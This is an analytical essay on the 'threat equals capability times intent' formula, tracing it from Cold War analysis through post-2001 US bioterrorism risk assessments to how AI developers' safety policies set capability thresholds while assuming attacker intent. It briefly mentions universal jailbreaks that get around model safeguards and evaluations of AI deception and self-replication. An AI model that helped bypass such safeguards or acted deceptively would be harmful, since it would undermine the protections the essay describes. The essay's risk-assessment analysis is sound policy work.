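# Capability, intent and the assessment of AI-enabled bioweapons risk

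## What does it mean to say that threat is capability times intent?

"Threat equals capability times intent" has been a stock phrase in defence and intelligence work for decades. In security analysis, a threat is the prospect that a particular actor will attack, which analysts judge from what the actor can do and wants to do. Capability covers the knowledge, skill, materials, money and organisation that determine whether an attempt would succeed. Intent means that the actor wants to carry out a given kind of attack enough to try.

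People have recently begun to apply the phrase to AI. AI developers and governments want to know whether AI systems make it easier to build biological weapons, and they mostly test capability, meaning whether a person can do things with an AI system that the same person could not do without one. They usually make an assumption about how many people would want to try. Whether this is a sensible way to assess the risk depends a good deal on what it means to multiply capability by intent.

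### Singer's formula and its spread

The American political scientist J. David Singer published the formula in 1958 as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent", in an article on disarmament titled "Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma". The United States and the Soviet Union were then arming against each other. Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, a government would stop perceiving a threat if it came to believe that the other side had lost either the means or the wish to attack. As Greenhough recounts in *The origin of threat assessment*, Singer concluded that states should transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. States did not do so, and Greenhough adds that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

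Singer's formula described what officials believe about a threat, but the everyday version leaves out the word "perception" and both uses of "estimated". Capability and intent are both estimates, and their errors multiply. An analyst who overstates an adversary's capability by a factor of two and its intent by a factor of three overstates the threat by a factor of six.

Intent has usually been harder to estimate than capability. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on the history and limits of the formula, cites a comparison of American and British assessments from around 1950. The two countries' analysts agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions, which the Americans inferred from Communist ideology while the British also looked at what the Soviet Union had done. Capability also had to be estimated, even when satellites could photograph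 the missiles. Vandepeer cites one author who thinks Cold War reports overestimated the Soviet threat by about two to one, and another who thinks American agencies knew overall Soviet capabilities fairly well.

The pairing of capability and intent predates Singer. Vandepeer finds British assessments of Germany organised around capabilities and intentions as early as 1928, and in 1950 the CIA titled an estimate *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. Singer put the idea into public debate as a memorable equation. Agencies later extended it from states to terrorists. Britain bases its terrorism threat levels partly on "what is known about terrorist intentions and capabilities". *Danger Zone*, an article on terrorism risk from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes the Biden administration's main counterterrorism memorandum, which uses "threat" as a synonym for terrorist intent and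 capability. Part of the appeal may be practical. Vandepeer cites the argument that agencies with high staff turnover keep the method because new analysts can learn it quickly.

Some versions add a third factor. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* adds access to the chosen target, and RMS, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, adds opportunity. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) adds the adversary's authority to engage a target. Vandepeer observes that these factors supplement capability and intent rather than replace them. Opportunity need not be a separate factor if capability means everything that decides whether an attempt would succeed, because capability then already includes most of it.

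### What multiplying implies

The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Vandepeer quotes, stated the main implication: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." An ally with a large arsenal poses no threat, and neither does an enemy with no means of attack. If the two factors were added instead, the ally's arsenal would count as a threat by itself.

Multiplying also means that a change in one factor matters more when the other is large. Suppose intent is the chance that an actor attempts an attack this year, capability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and capability rises from 10% to 20%. If the actor is 50% likely to try, the yearly chance of a successful attack goes from 5% to 10%, a rise of five percentage points. If the actor is 1% likely to try, it goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.1 percentage points. The risk doubles in both cases, so an analyst who has measured only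 capability can tell that it doubled, provided intent stayed the same, but not whether the increase is large enough to worry about.

All this holds for probabilities, but many organisations multiply scores instead, which can rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose a scheme rates capability and intent from 1 to 5, and each step stands for a tenfold change in probability, from 1 in 100,000 for a score of 1 to 1 in 10 for a score of 5. (Expert ratings of rare events can span a range that wide.) Group A scores 2 for capability and 3 for intent, which makes 6. Group B scores 5 and 1, which makes 5, so A is rated the bigger threat. But A's chance of making a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million, while B's is 1 in 10 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a million, which is ten times higher.

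Dividing a score by the maximum of 25 does not turn it into a probability. A's score of 6 becomes 24%, but nothing in the example has a 24% chance of happening. The scale also lacks the property that Betts stressed, because its lowest score is 1 and so no product can be zero.

Real schemes have the same problem. *Danger Zone* describes how one component of the US Defense Department compares a survey of threats with a survey of its own operations, turns the difference into a probability category from 1 to 4, and multiplies that by a consequence category from 1 to 4 to get a score from 1 to 16. The 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed 17 sailors, is an example of consequence category 1, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are an example of category 3. The consequence number for the 2001 attacks is three times as high, but the death toll was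 more than 170 times as high. Such a scheme has some value because it gives commanders a common way to compare expert opinions, but it cannot give them the probability of an attack.

### Counting expected attacks

Vandepeer's main objection to Singer's model is that analysts built it for states. They knew where the Soviet Union was, and could largely take its hostility for granted and concentrate on its forces. A terrorist group, however, may hide its existence. A lone actor, meaning an individual or very small group that no state or terrorist organisation directs, may be unknown to everyone until the attack, so analysts have nobody whose intent they could estimate.

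One answer is to stop asking about a particular adversary and count. For a given kind of actor, an analyst needs the following quantities:

- the actor population, which is the number of people or groups of that kind, whether or not they mean harm;
- the attempt rate, which is the share of that population that begins a serious effort in a given year;
- the success rate, which is the probability that someone who makes a serious attempt completes it.

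Their product is a number of attacks per year:

**Expected successful attacks a year = actor population × attempt rate × success rate**

For each kind of actor, the analyst multiplies the attempt rate, which represents intent, by the success rate, which represents capability, and then adds up the results. Models of AI-enabled attacks divide these quantities more finely, and one of them uses six parameters.

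The figures below are invented only to show the arithmetic. Novices here are people with at most basic technical training, such as a bachelor's degree in science, and specialists are people with relevant laboratory experience.

| Kind of actor | Actor population | Attempt rate per year | Success rate | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 |
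| Specialists | 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | | | 0.0015 |

The novices make one attempt every two years on average and almost always fail, whereas the specialists average one attempt a century but account for two thirds of the expected successful attacks. The total of 0.0015 successful attacks a year is equivalent to one in about 670 years. If attacks happen independently, the probability of at least one success in a given year is nearly equal to this annual total, or about 0.15%, because the total is so small.

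The kinds of actor are kept apart because pooling them can distort the estimate. The two groups in the table together make 0.51 attempts a year, and the average success rate across all 5,050,000 people is about 0.2%. Multiplying these gives 0.0010 attacks a year, which is a third too low because, in this example, the people most likely to succeed are also the most likely to try. If the specialists were less inclined to try than the novices, pooling would make the estimate too high. Real actors also differ in both capability and intent. RAND observes that large, geographically concentrated groups have had the intent and capability for very harmful attacks, whereas scattered individuals and cells may have better access to targets but less capability and less commitment to causing great harm.

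The attempt rate is the hardest term to estimate. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe it directly, and a tenfold error in a group's attempt rate produces a tenfold error in that group's contribution to the answer. Writing the equation down doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but it does require the analyst to quantify it, which a verdict such as "moderate threat" does not.

### From threat to risk

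An attack that succeeds may kill one person or a great many, and neither Singer's formula nor the expected-attacks equation distinguishes between them. Homeland-security analysts therefore place threat inside a larger formula:

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Vulnerability is how open a target is to attack, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* defines the threat term as a function of a group's intent and capability, so the newer formula contains the older one.

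Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. Threat can then be measured as the number of attempts a year, vulnerability as the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence as the average number of deaths, or the average cost, when it does. Their product is deaths or dollars a year. The success rate in the expected-attacks equation covers both the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences, so multiplying expected attacks by average harm gives the same kind of figure. An analyst who included the attacker's skill in both threat and vulnerability would count it twice.

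Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that formulas of this type can misdirect spending on protection. One of his objections generalizes the pooling error above. The terms may be correlated, and a formula that ignores the correlation can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, attackers choose their targets, and they may attack a target because it is weak. Analysts can still multiply the terms, but they have to check each time whether changing one would change another.

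According to the account Vandepeer cites, some analysts after September 2001 found terrorists' intentions and capabilities so hard to estimate that they listed vulnerabilities instead. Such a list can never be complete, because a large industrial country has a practically unlimited number of possible targets. It also doesn't show which of them anyone means to attack. Official bioterrorism assessments also had to find a way to deal with intent.

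### What an AI system changes

Three further terms connect the formula to AI. Uplift is how much better people with an AI system perform a task than people with only existing tools. Baseline risk is the yearly probability or expected harm of an attack without the AI system. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to that baseline.

The factor that an AI system changes most directly is capability, and so the success rate. If a system explains a procedure or finds a mistake, a person who was already trying becomes more likely to succeed. The system does not thereby give anyone a reason to attack. It might still affect the attempt rate indirectly, if people who had thought an attack beyond them changed their minds, and it might affect consequences if it made a successful attack larger. Where only the success rate changes, the marginal risk from one kind of actor, in expected attacks a year,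 is:

**Marginal risk = actor population × attempt rate × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)**

Uplift is relevant only to the term in brackets. It may not equal that term, because a task in an experiment usually covers only part of what a real attempt would involve.

With the invented figures used earlier, if an AI system raises the novices' success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and leaves the specialists' rate unchanged, the novices' expected attacks rise from 0.0005 to 0.005 a year. The total rises from 0.0015 to 0.006, four times the baseline. The marginal risk is therefore 0.0045 attacks a year, or one extra attack in about 220 years.

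The marginal risk also depends on the guess about intent. With the same uplift, it is one extra attack in about 2,200 years if novices attempt attacks at a tenth of the assumed rate, and one in about 22 years if they attempt them at ten times the assumed rate. Even a perfect experiment on uplift could not show which rate is right.

When there is more than one kind of actor, even the relative increase depends on how often each kind tries. If novices try at a tenth of the assumed rate, specialists make up nearly all of the baseline, and the same tenfold improvement in novices' success raises the total by about 43% instead of quadrupling it. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticised American officials for assessing relative rather than absolute risk when deciding what to spend on protection. Focusing on a tenfold uplift can lead to the same mistake, because it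 sounds alarming however many people are trying, even if none are.

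## How did bioterrorism risk assessments after 2001 estimate intent?

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The US government began to spend heavily on biological defence and had to decide which diseases to prepare for. A 2004 presidential directive made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for assessing the threat, and DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. To compare diseases, its analysts had to estimate numerically what terrorists would choose to do.

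### The terrorist in the 2006 assessment

DHS classified its results, so much of what the public knows about the assessment comes from a review that DHS requested. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published the review in 2008 as *A Call for Change*. According to its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, DHS borrowed its approach from nuclear engineering. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by drawing a tree of everything that might go wrong, with a probability on each branch. They multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that sequence of events, then multiply by the deaths it would cause to get the path's contribution to the total risk.

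DHS's tree followed a biological attack through 17 stages. At five, the authorities might detect or stop the attack. At the other twelve, the terrorists made a choice, such as which of eight kinds of target to attack or which of 28 agents (disease-causing organisms and toxins) to use. Each choice had a probability, which could depend on earlier choices. The analysts worked through a separate tree for each agent, and the largest contained 192,928 scenarios.

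Only the first stage, "Frequency of Initiation by Terrorist Group", covered how often anyone would start an attack. It used four possible rates of attempts, each with a probability, but the committee's public report does not give the four figures. Each rate is equivalent to the actor population multiplied by the attempt rate in the expected-attacks equation. The rates were Poisson, meaning that attempts occur independently and at a constant average rate. The committee doubted the rate would stay constant, because after any detected attack the government would change its defences, making nearly every probability in the tree out of date.

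A later stage covered whether a group that had succeeded once would attack again, and the committee found a mathematical mistake in it. If each further attack has a 90% chance of evading the authorities, the expected total is ten attacks, but DHS's formula gave 1.25. DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake in the whole assessment and said it had no effect on the results.

The probabilities were the opinions of experts, most of them from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, although DHS later stressed that intelligence analysts had supplied the judgements about terrorists. Three of the 28 agents together received about 80% of the probability of selection. The ranking of agents therefore depended heavily on opinions about which ones terrorists would prefer, and the committee wanted DHS to print those opinions next to the ranking. DHS itself listed terrorist organisations'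 preferences among the assessment's critical knowledge gaps.

DHS also asked the experts how unsure they were about each probability, and ran each tree 500 times with different values to reflect their uncertainty. The National Academies committee showed that this made no difference to the expected harm, which depends only on the average of the values an expert considers possible. This matters for intent because the highest value usually dominates the average. If an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an attempt is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 20, and it would be nearly the same if the lower figure were 1 in a million.

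Finally, DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 figures added up to 1. The committee objected that these figures would not change if a defence cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. They would also stay the same if intent rose and terrorists attempted ten times as many attacks but otherwise made the same choices. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the assessment did not indicate how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

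In a written reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the White House and parts of the department had asked for relative risk, and that its staff could easily reverse the division used to calculate it. Relative risk is enough for an official with a fixed budget who must decide which vaccine to buy first, but it doesn't help an official decide how large the budget should be.

### The objection to fixed probabilities

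The committee's deeper objection was that DHS had modelled terrorists like a natural hazard, without accounting for how they respond to defences. A terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled a drug may switch to a disease that the drug doesn't treat. DHS's tree fixed the chance of choosing each agent beforehand, regardless of how many people the agent would kill. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less deadly than they had thought, the modelled terrorists would still choose it just as often. For decisions this complex, the committee wrote, the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

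Analysts who assume that terrorists choose weapons with fixed probabilities can greatly overstate what a defence achieves. Suppose, as an invented example, that terrorists choose weapon X 70% of the time and weapon Y 30% of the time, and that an attack with X would kill 1,000 people and one with Y 800. The expected toll is 940 deaths per attack. The government then buys a treatment that cuts deaths from X to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls by two thirds, to 310. If the terrorists notice and always use Y, it falls by only 15%, to 800.

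The National Academies' chapter on remedies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, proposed models in which terrorists choose the most damaging attack after seeing the defences. It also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists. The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

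DHS accepted most of the review's conclusions and had begun to act on several, but it disputed the objection to fixed probabilities and saw no reason to discard the assessment. It pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". It also said the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and reasoning before giving their probabilities, so the figures already reflected an intelligent adversary. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a 2007 meeting that this was possible.

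DHS also argued that the proposed alternative amounted to planning for the worst case. A terrorist who always picks the most damaging option must know which option that is, but even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* each option would achieve, which DHS did not have.

Barry Ezell and co-authors gave a longer defence of using probabilities in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, whether the judgement concerns a terrorist, a natural hazard or a machine. That is true, and an expert can estimate how likely a terrorist is to choose a given weapon this year. But the terrorist may know things that the expert does not, and the estimate can go out of date as soon as the government acts on it. DHS wanted the assessment to guide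 spending on defences, so the committee had the stronger case on this point. DHS was right, however, that the committee's replacement would assume a terrorist who is too well informed.

Both sides were mainly arguing about *which* attack terrorists would choose. The committee recommended that DHS delete the first stage of the tree, which covered whether terrorists would attack at all, and its own alternative models left out the frequency of attack. The committee wanted DHS to report absolute risk, but a model without a frequency can at most estimate the harm to expect if somebody attacks. That estimate could be the same whether a country faces an attempt every year or every thousand years.

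### Inferring threat from vulnerability

Other critics thought that the government had hardly tried to find out what terrorists wanted. The best known was Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), he wrote that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion in four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". He acknowledged that al-Qaeda had spent several years trying to learn how to make biological weapons, but objected that officials looked at how vulnerable the country was and what biology made possible, and treated the result as an estimate of what terrorists would do.

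Such officials estimate vulnerability and consequence in the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and assume that threat is large. Vandepeer describes much the same habit in analysts who listed vulnerabilities because they could not estimate intentions.

Leitenberg thought that government exercises made the problem worse. Officials who took part saw a catastrophe unfold, but the organisers had written the terrorists' success into the script. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), a summary of his monograph, cites Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise. Leitenberg called its assumptions "grossly misleading" because the fictional terrorists had made and spread a kind of weapon that neither the American nor the Soviet programme ever achieved. His objection concerns capability as much as intent. The exercise assumed both, so it could show only how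 well the authorities would respond.

Leitenberg was arguing against politicians who made very strong claims about bioterrorism. Bill Frist, then the majority leader of the US Senate, called it "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today", according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology of an earlier book by Leitenberg. In a newspaper article, *Bioterrorism, hyped*, Leitenberg (2006) also accused people of exaggerating the risk "systematically and deliberately" while the country neglected pandemic influenza. That accusation is about officials' motives and is harder to establish than the charge that they skipped a step in the analysis.

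A common reply to sceptics is that the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones. If large biological attacks happened on average once a decade, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would be about 5%, so thirty years without one would be good evidence against a rate that high. But the chance would be 74% at one attack a century and 97% at one every thousand years, so the same record would barely help to distinguish between these two rates, although one is ten times the other.

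The past is also a worse guide if the technology changes. According to a 2018 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, true weapons of mass destruction were out of terrorists' reach in all but a few scenarios, but new technology could change this dramatically.

The reply correctly shows that the threat could be greater than the historical record suggests, but it doesn't answer Leitenberg's criticism of officials. Showing that the threat is greater would still require the analysis of terrorists' intentions and abilities that he said was missing.

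### Asking experts for a forecast

Another approach is to ask knowledgeable people how likely an attack is, without building a tree. In June 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), with answers collected the previous winter and spring from 85 specialists in security and weapons proliferation. He had asked them for the percentage probability of a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological attack somewhere in the world within five years and within ten.

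The median estimate of the chance of a major biological attack within ten years was 20%. The average was higher, at 32.6%, because a minority gave very high figures. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), an American research laboratory's study of the survey, reports unusually large numbers of answers between 50% and 59%. Some of these may come from people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know.

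No major biological attack took place in the ten years to June 2015, but this is only weak evidence that the experts' estimates were too high. An expert who gave an attack a 20% chance expected it not to happen. Even an expert who said 50% gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, compared with 99% for a sceptic who said 1%, so the ten years without an attack favour the sceptic by only about two to one. Having 85 experts does not make the evidence stronger, because they were all forecasting the same single event.

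Including the other weapons makes the test a little stronger. Nobody carried out a nuclear attack or a major radiological one either, and the average forecasts for these were 29.2% and 40%. If biological, nuclear and radiological attacks are independent, the averages imply a 29% chance that none of them would occur. This is mild evidence that the average forecast was too high. The forecast for chemical weapons is harder to score, since the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013 and the survey focused mainly on proliferation and terrorism.

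The survey is also limited as evidence about intent because each forecast combines how many people would try with how often they would succeed. An expert who imagined many incompetent plotters and one who imagined a few skilled ones could both have answered 20% over ten years, or about 2.2% a year. If a new technology then made plotters more competent, the first expert might need to raise the forecast a great deal and the second hardly at all, but the survey does not show which assumption lay behind an answer.

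Some people who cited the survey also misstated its question. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) collected works that cite the survey, and one of them, a 2005 paper by Edieal Pinker, gives the figures as probabilities of an attack on the United States. Lugar had asked about attacks anywhere in the world.

### Predicting events that have hardly ever happened

In 2009 the Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, how well the country could anticipate catastrophic terrorist attacks for which there was little or no historical record. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) called it "misguided" to put predictive models into use without the normal scientific tests, as some people had advised because they considered the danger so urgent. It recommended a long programme of research in which scientists would check and reproduce small successes before building on them.

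The difficulty is clear in DHS's tree. Engineers can compare a model of valve failures with thousands of real valves, but nobody has a comparable record of groups deciding whether to attempt a biological attack, so a model of that decision can be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing.

Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns* reported that JASON also wanted officials to study motivation alongside intent, capability and opportunity. By the time an actor intends to attack, the authorities may have little time left. Researchers can study motivation, the reasons that might lead to that intent, in people who have not yet decided to attack, and governments may be able to address it.

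In "Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?" (2011), the political scientist Gregory Koblentz reviewed forecasts of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. He divided the experts into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists, and warned that judgements about such rare events are prone to cognitive bias. Using an explicit model does not necessarily settle the disagreement. Matthew Bunn in 2006 and John Mueller in 2009 used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions.

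Assessors of AI risk have drawn on this literature. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, cites the National Academies' review, Ezell, JASON, Koblentz and the Lugar survey as prior work, and follows their advice to keep the model simple and have several experts check the estimates. Two of the model's six parameters determine whether an attempt succeeds, and two determine how much harm follows. The other two are the number of people of each type and the share of them who would attempt an attack in a given year.

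Righetti's model at least shows the share of people who would attempt an attack, so readers can change it and see how the result changes. But the evidence still has the same imbalance as DHS's tree, with more detail on carrying out an attack than on the decision to attack. Specialists can break an attack into steps, and AI developers can test, for example, whether a person can follow a laboratory procedure or draw up a plan. The decision to attack can't be broken down this way, so estimates of how often people will make it still rest largely on expert judgement, as they did in 2006.

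## Which part of the formula did AI safety policies adopt?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They could base a threshold on what a model can do, on an estimate of risk, or on other factors such as safeguards, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). To estimate the risk of an attack, a company would have needed some idea of how many people would attempt one. Most companies instead adopted the capability half of the formula and largely assumed intent. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release.

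A capability threshold is an if-then rule. If the developer's tests show that a model can do certain things, the developer takes steps it announced beforehand, such as limiting the model to verified users or not releasing it publicly. The developer still has to decide whose attacks it wants to prevent, because help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to an expert.

### The attackers in developers' policies

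James Zhang's master's capstone at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), quotes the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. The table gives the descriptions of biological and chemical attackers for five of those developers. The first row uses a newer Anthropic policy than Zhang did, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

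| Developer and date of policy | Attackers described | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree; a well-resourced team | Education, money, expert support |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; an expert; non-state actors | Skill |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors | Resources |
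| Meta, April 2026 | Actors of low, moderate or high skill; small cells; a well-resourced group | Skill, resources, group size |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors, for example with a science or engineering education; experts with PhD-level education | Education, skill |

All five developers describe the attacker by skill, education or resources, and their thresholds concern how much a model would help such a person. None of these descriptions includes how many people fit it or what share of them would try to build a biological weapon.

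Those numbers could differ a great deal from one description to another. Far more people have an undergraduate science degree than a doctorate in a relevant field. If both groups attempted attacks at the same rate, a model that helped everyone with a science degree would affect many more attempts than one that helped only people with doctorates. People with doctorates might also be more or less inclined to attack, and the policies don't address that.

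The policies assume that the attacker already has intent. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, writes of a "malicious" actor, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, of a "determined" one. Meta wants its tests to "model competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI tries to match what it could expect from "threat actors attempting to misuse the model". In terms of the expected-attacks equation, these developers want to know the success rate of people who make an attempt. This is reasonable for a test, since a half-hearted tester would miss abilities that a real attacker would find, but it means that the analysis starts from the assumption that someone makes an attempt.

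The other policies in Zhang's survey vary widely in how much they specify. Magic describes a cyberattacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million worth of computing. For biological and chemical weapons, Amazon specifies only that the person is not an expert in the subject. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Some policies just say "terrorists", which indicates intent but not skill level. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have largely published no such descriptions, citing DeepSeek as one example. These developers can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so they have the most reason to think about attackers before release.

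### Where Anthropic's policy counts people

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the one for existing kinds of weapon if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The other threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities. "Otherwise" means, for example, if no AI models were better than the best of 2023, and the small number of specialists means "hundreds".

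That is the only count of people in either threshold. It covers the experts whose help an attacker would need, and it explains why a team might find it hard to hire one. Anthropic doesn't say how many such teams there are, although it says it has in mind the sorts of teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Calling a team realistic implies that people with those resources might want to attack, but the policy cites no evidence on whether they do.

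Anthropic has also changed its description of the better-resourced attacker. In March 2025, according to its public record of revisions, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The version that Zhang surveyed in April 2026 gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example, and in May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, to "better track the threat model of concern". Governments and private teams differ in number and in why they might want such a weapon, so switching from one to the other changes the actor population, and probably the attempt rate, even if the model's abilities stay the same. Anthropic's short explanation does not address the actor population or the attempt rate.

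Anthropic came closest to counting attackers in May 2025, when it decided which thieves its security measures had to stop. It excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from people with basic training depends on many users having access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so they would not change the risk much.

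This is the expected-attacks equation without the attempt rate. Comparing many users with a few employees shows which group is more dangerous only if employees are not vastly more inclined to attack than users. That is very likely true, but it is an assumption about intent.

Anthropic also considers intent when it exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. When it described its plans for these exemptions in 2024, it said it would judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and by whether their project was beneficial. Such a check assesses one person's intent. It can keep out a dangerous applicant, but it doesn't show how many people who never apply are dangerous.

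The policy now also requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. That risk depends on how many people attempt an attack. Anthropic's list of required contents includes threat models, evidence about what its models can do, and safeguards, but not the frequency of attempts. Its staff could still include an estimate in the threat model or under "additional relevant factors".

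### More dangerous than what?

Developers' interest in what a model *adds* comes in large part from a debate about open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and co-authors set out a framework for judging such models by their marginal risk. As Zhang summarises it, the framework compares a model with what people can already access. If a malicious person could find the same information in a library, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

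The approach made it harder to present every alarming answer from a model as a new danger. It also suited analysts who had no estimate of intent, because they could still estimate the relative increase in risk, though not the number of extra attacks.

Marginal risk also depends on which tools count as already available, and that has become harder to decide as more companies release capable models. Suppose novices succeed once in 1,000 attempts with the tools of 2023, and once in 100 with either a developer's new model or a rival's existing one. The new model makes success ten times as likely as it was with the 2023 tools, but adds nothing for people who can already use the rival's model.

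Anthropic uses both comparisons. Its threshold for novel weapons is set relative to the models of 2023, and its "marginal risk analysis" is the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic recognises that this argument could excuse a lot. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's oversight trust must approve the Risk Report. These are sensible precautions against choosing a convenient baseline, but they concern the success rate and competing AI systems, and neither comparison measures how many novices are trying.

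### A taxonomy without motive

Zhang's remedy for vague descriptions is to make developers specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers commit themselves to an analysis before they run a trial. Otherwise two companies may seem to have measured the same risk when they assumed different attackers. He proposes rating an attacker on six attributes:

- skill in using and modifying AI systems;
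- prior knowledge of the relevant field;
- organisation;
- infrastructure, such as access to a laboratory;
- money;
- time.

In Zhang's taxonomy, infrastructure has four levels and each of the other attributes has five, which allows 12,500 combinations. Motive is not an attribute because he set out to classify the capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a "radicalized graduate researcher" in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory with little money. Zhang describes this person as ideologically committed, but the rating does not account for that commitment, and most of the rating would also fit many harmless graduate students. Time is a partial exception, because Zhang defines it as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective. It distinguishes patient attackers from impulsive ones, but only among people who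 already have that objective.

Zhang used data about people with real intent to set some of his levels. He based the levels for money mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost $50,000 or less, which is the top of his second-lowest level. By that standard, the team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which has millions of dollars, is a very unusual attacker. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme.

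Records of this kind can show whether a description resembles anyone who has attacked. They cover only people who tried, so an analyst estimating an attempt rate would also need to know how many people with similar resources did not try.

His argument for stating assumptions also applies to intent. Two developers could agree on all six attributes and on how much a model helps, yet reach very different estimates of risk because one thinks a hundred times as many people would try. If neither states how many people they expect to try, nobody can see why their estimates differ.

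### Methods that name intent

A few methods do include intent, at least implicitly. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models with a method that the laboratory had developed with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The method covers the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the threat possible. A human attacker's intent would come under the threat source, although that category is wider than intent. The paper also applies the method to dangers such as deception and self-replication by AI systems, where the source need not be a person.

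The Shanghai researchers use all three dimensions to identify unacceptable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. From these they set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which a developer should stop. But their tests for biological risk measure whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, what it knows about biological hazards, and whether it refuses inappropriate requests. They could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling. The threat source therefore affects which scenarios the researchers consider but not a model's test scores, which would be the same whether ten people or ten thousand wanted to misuse it.

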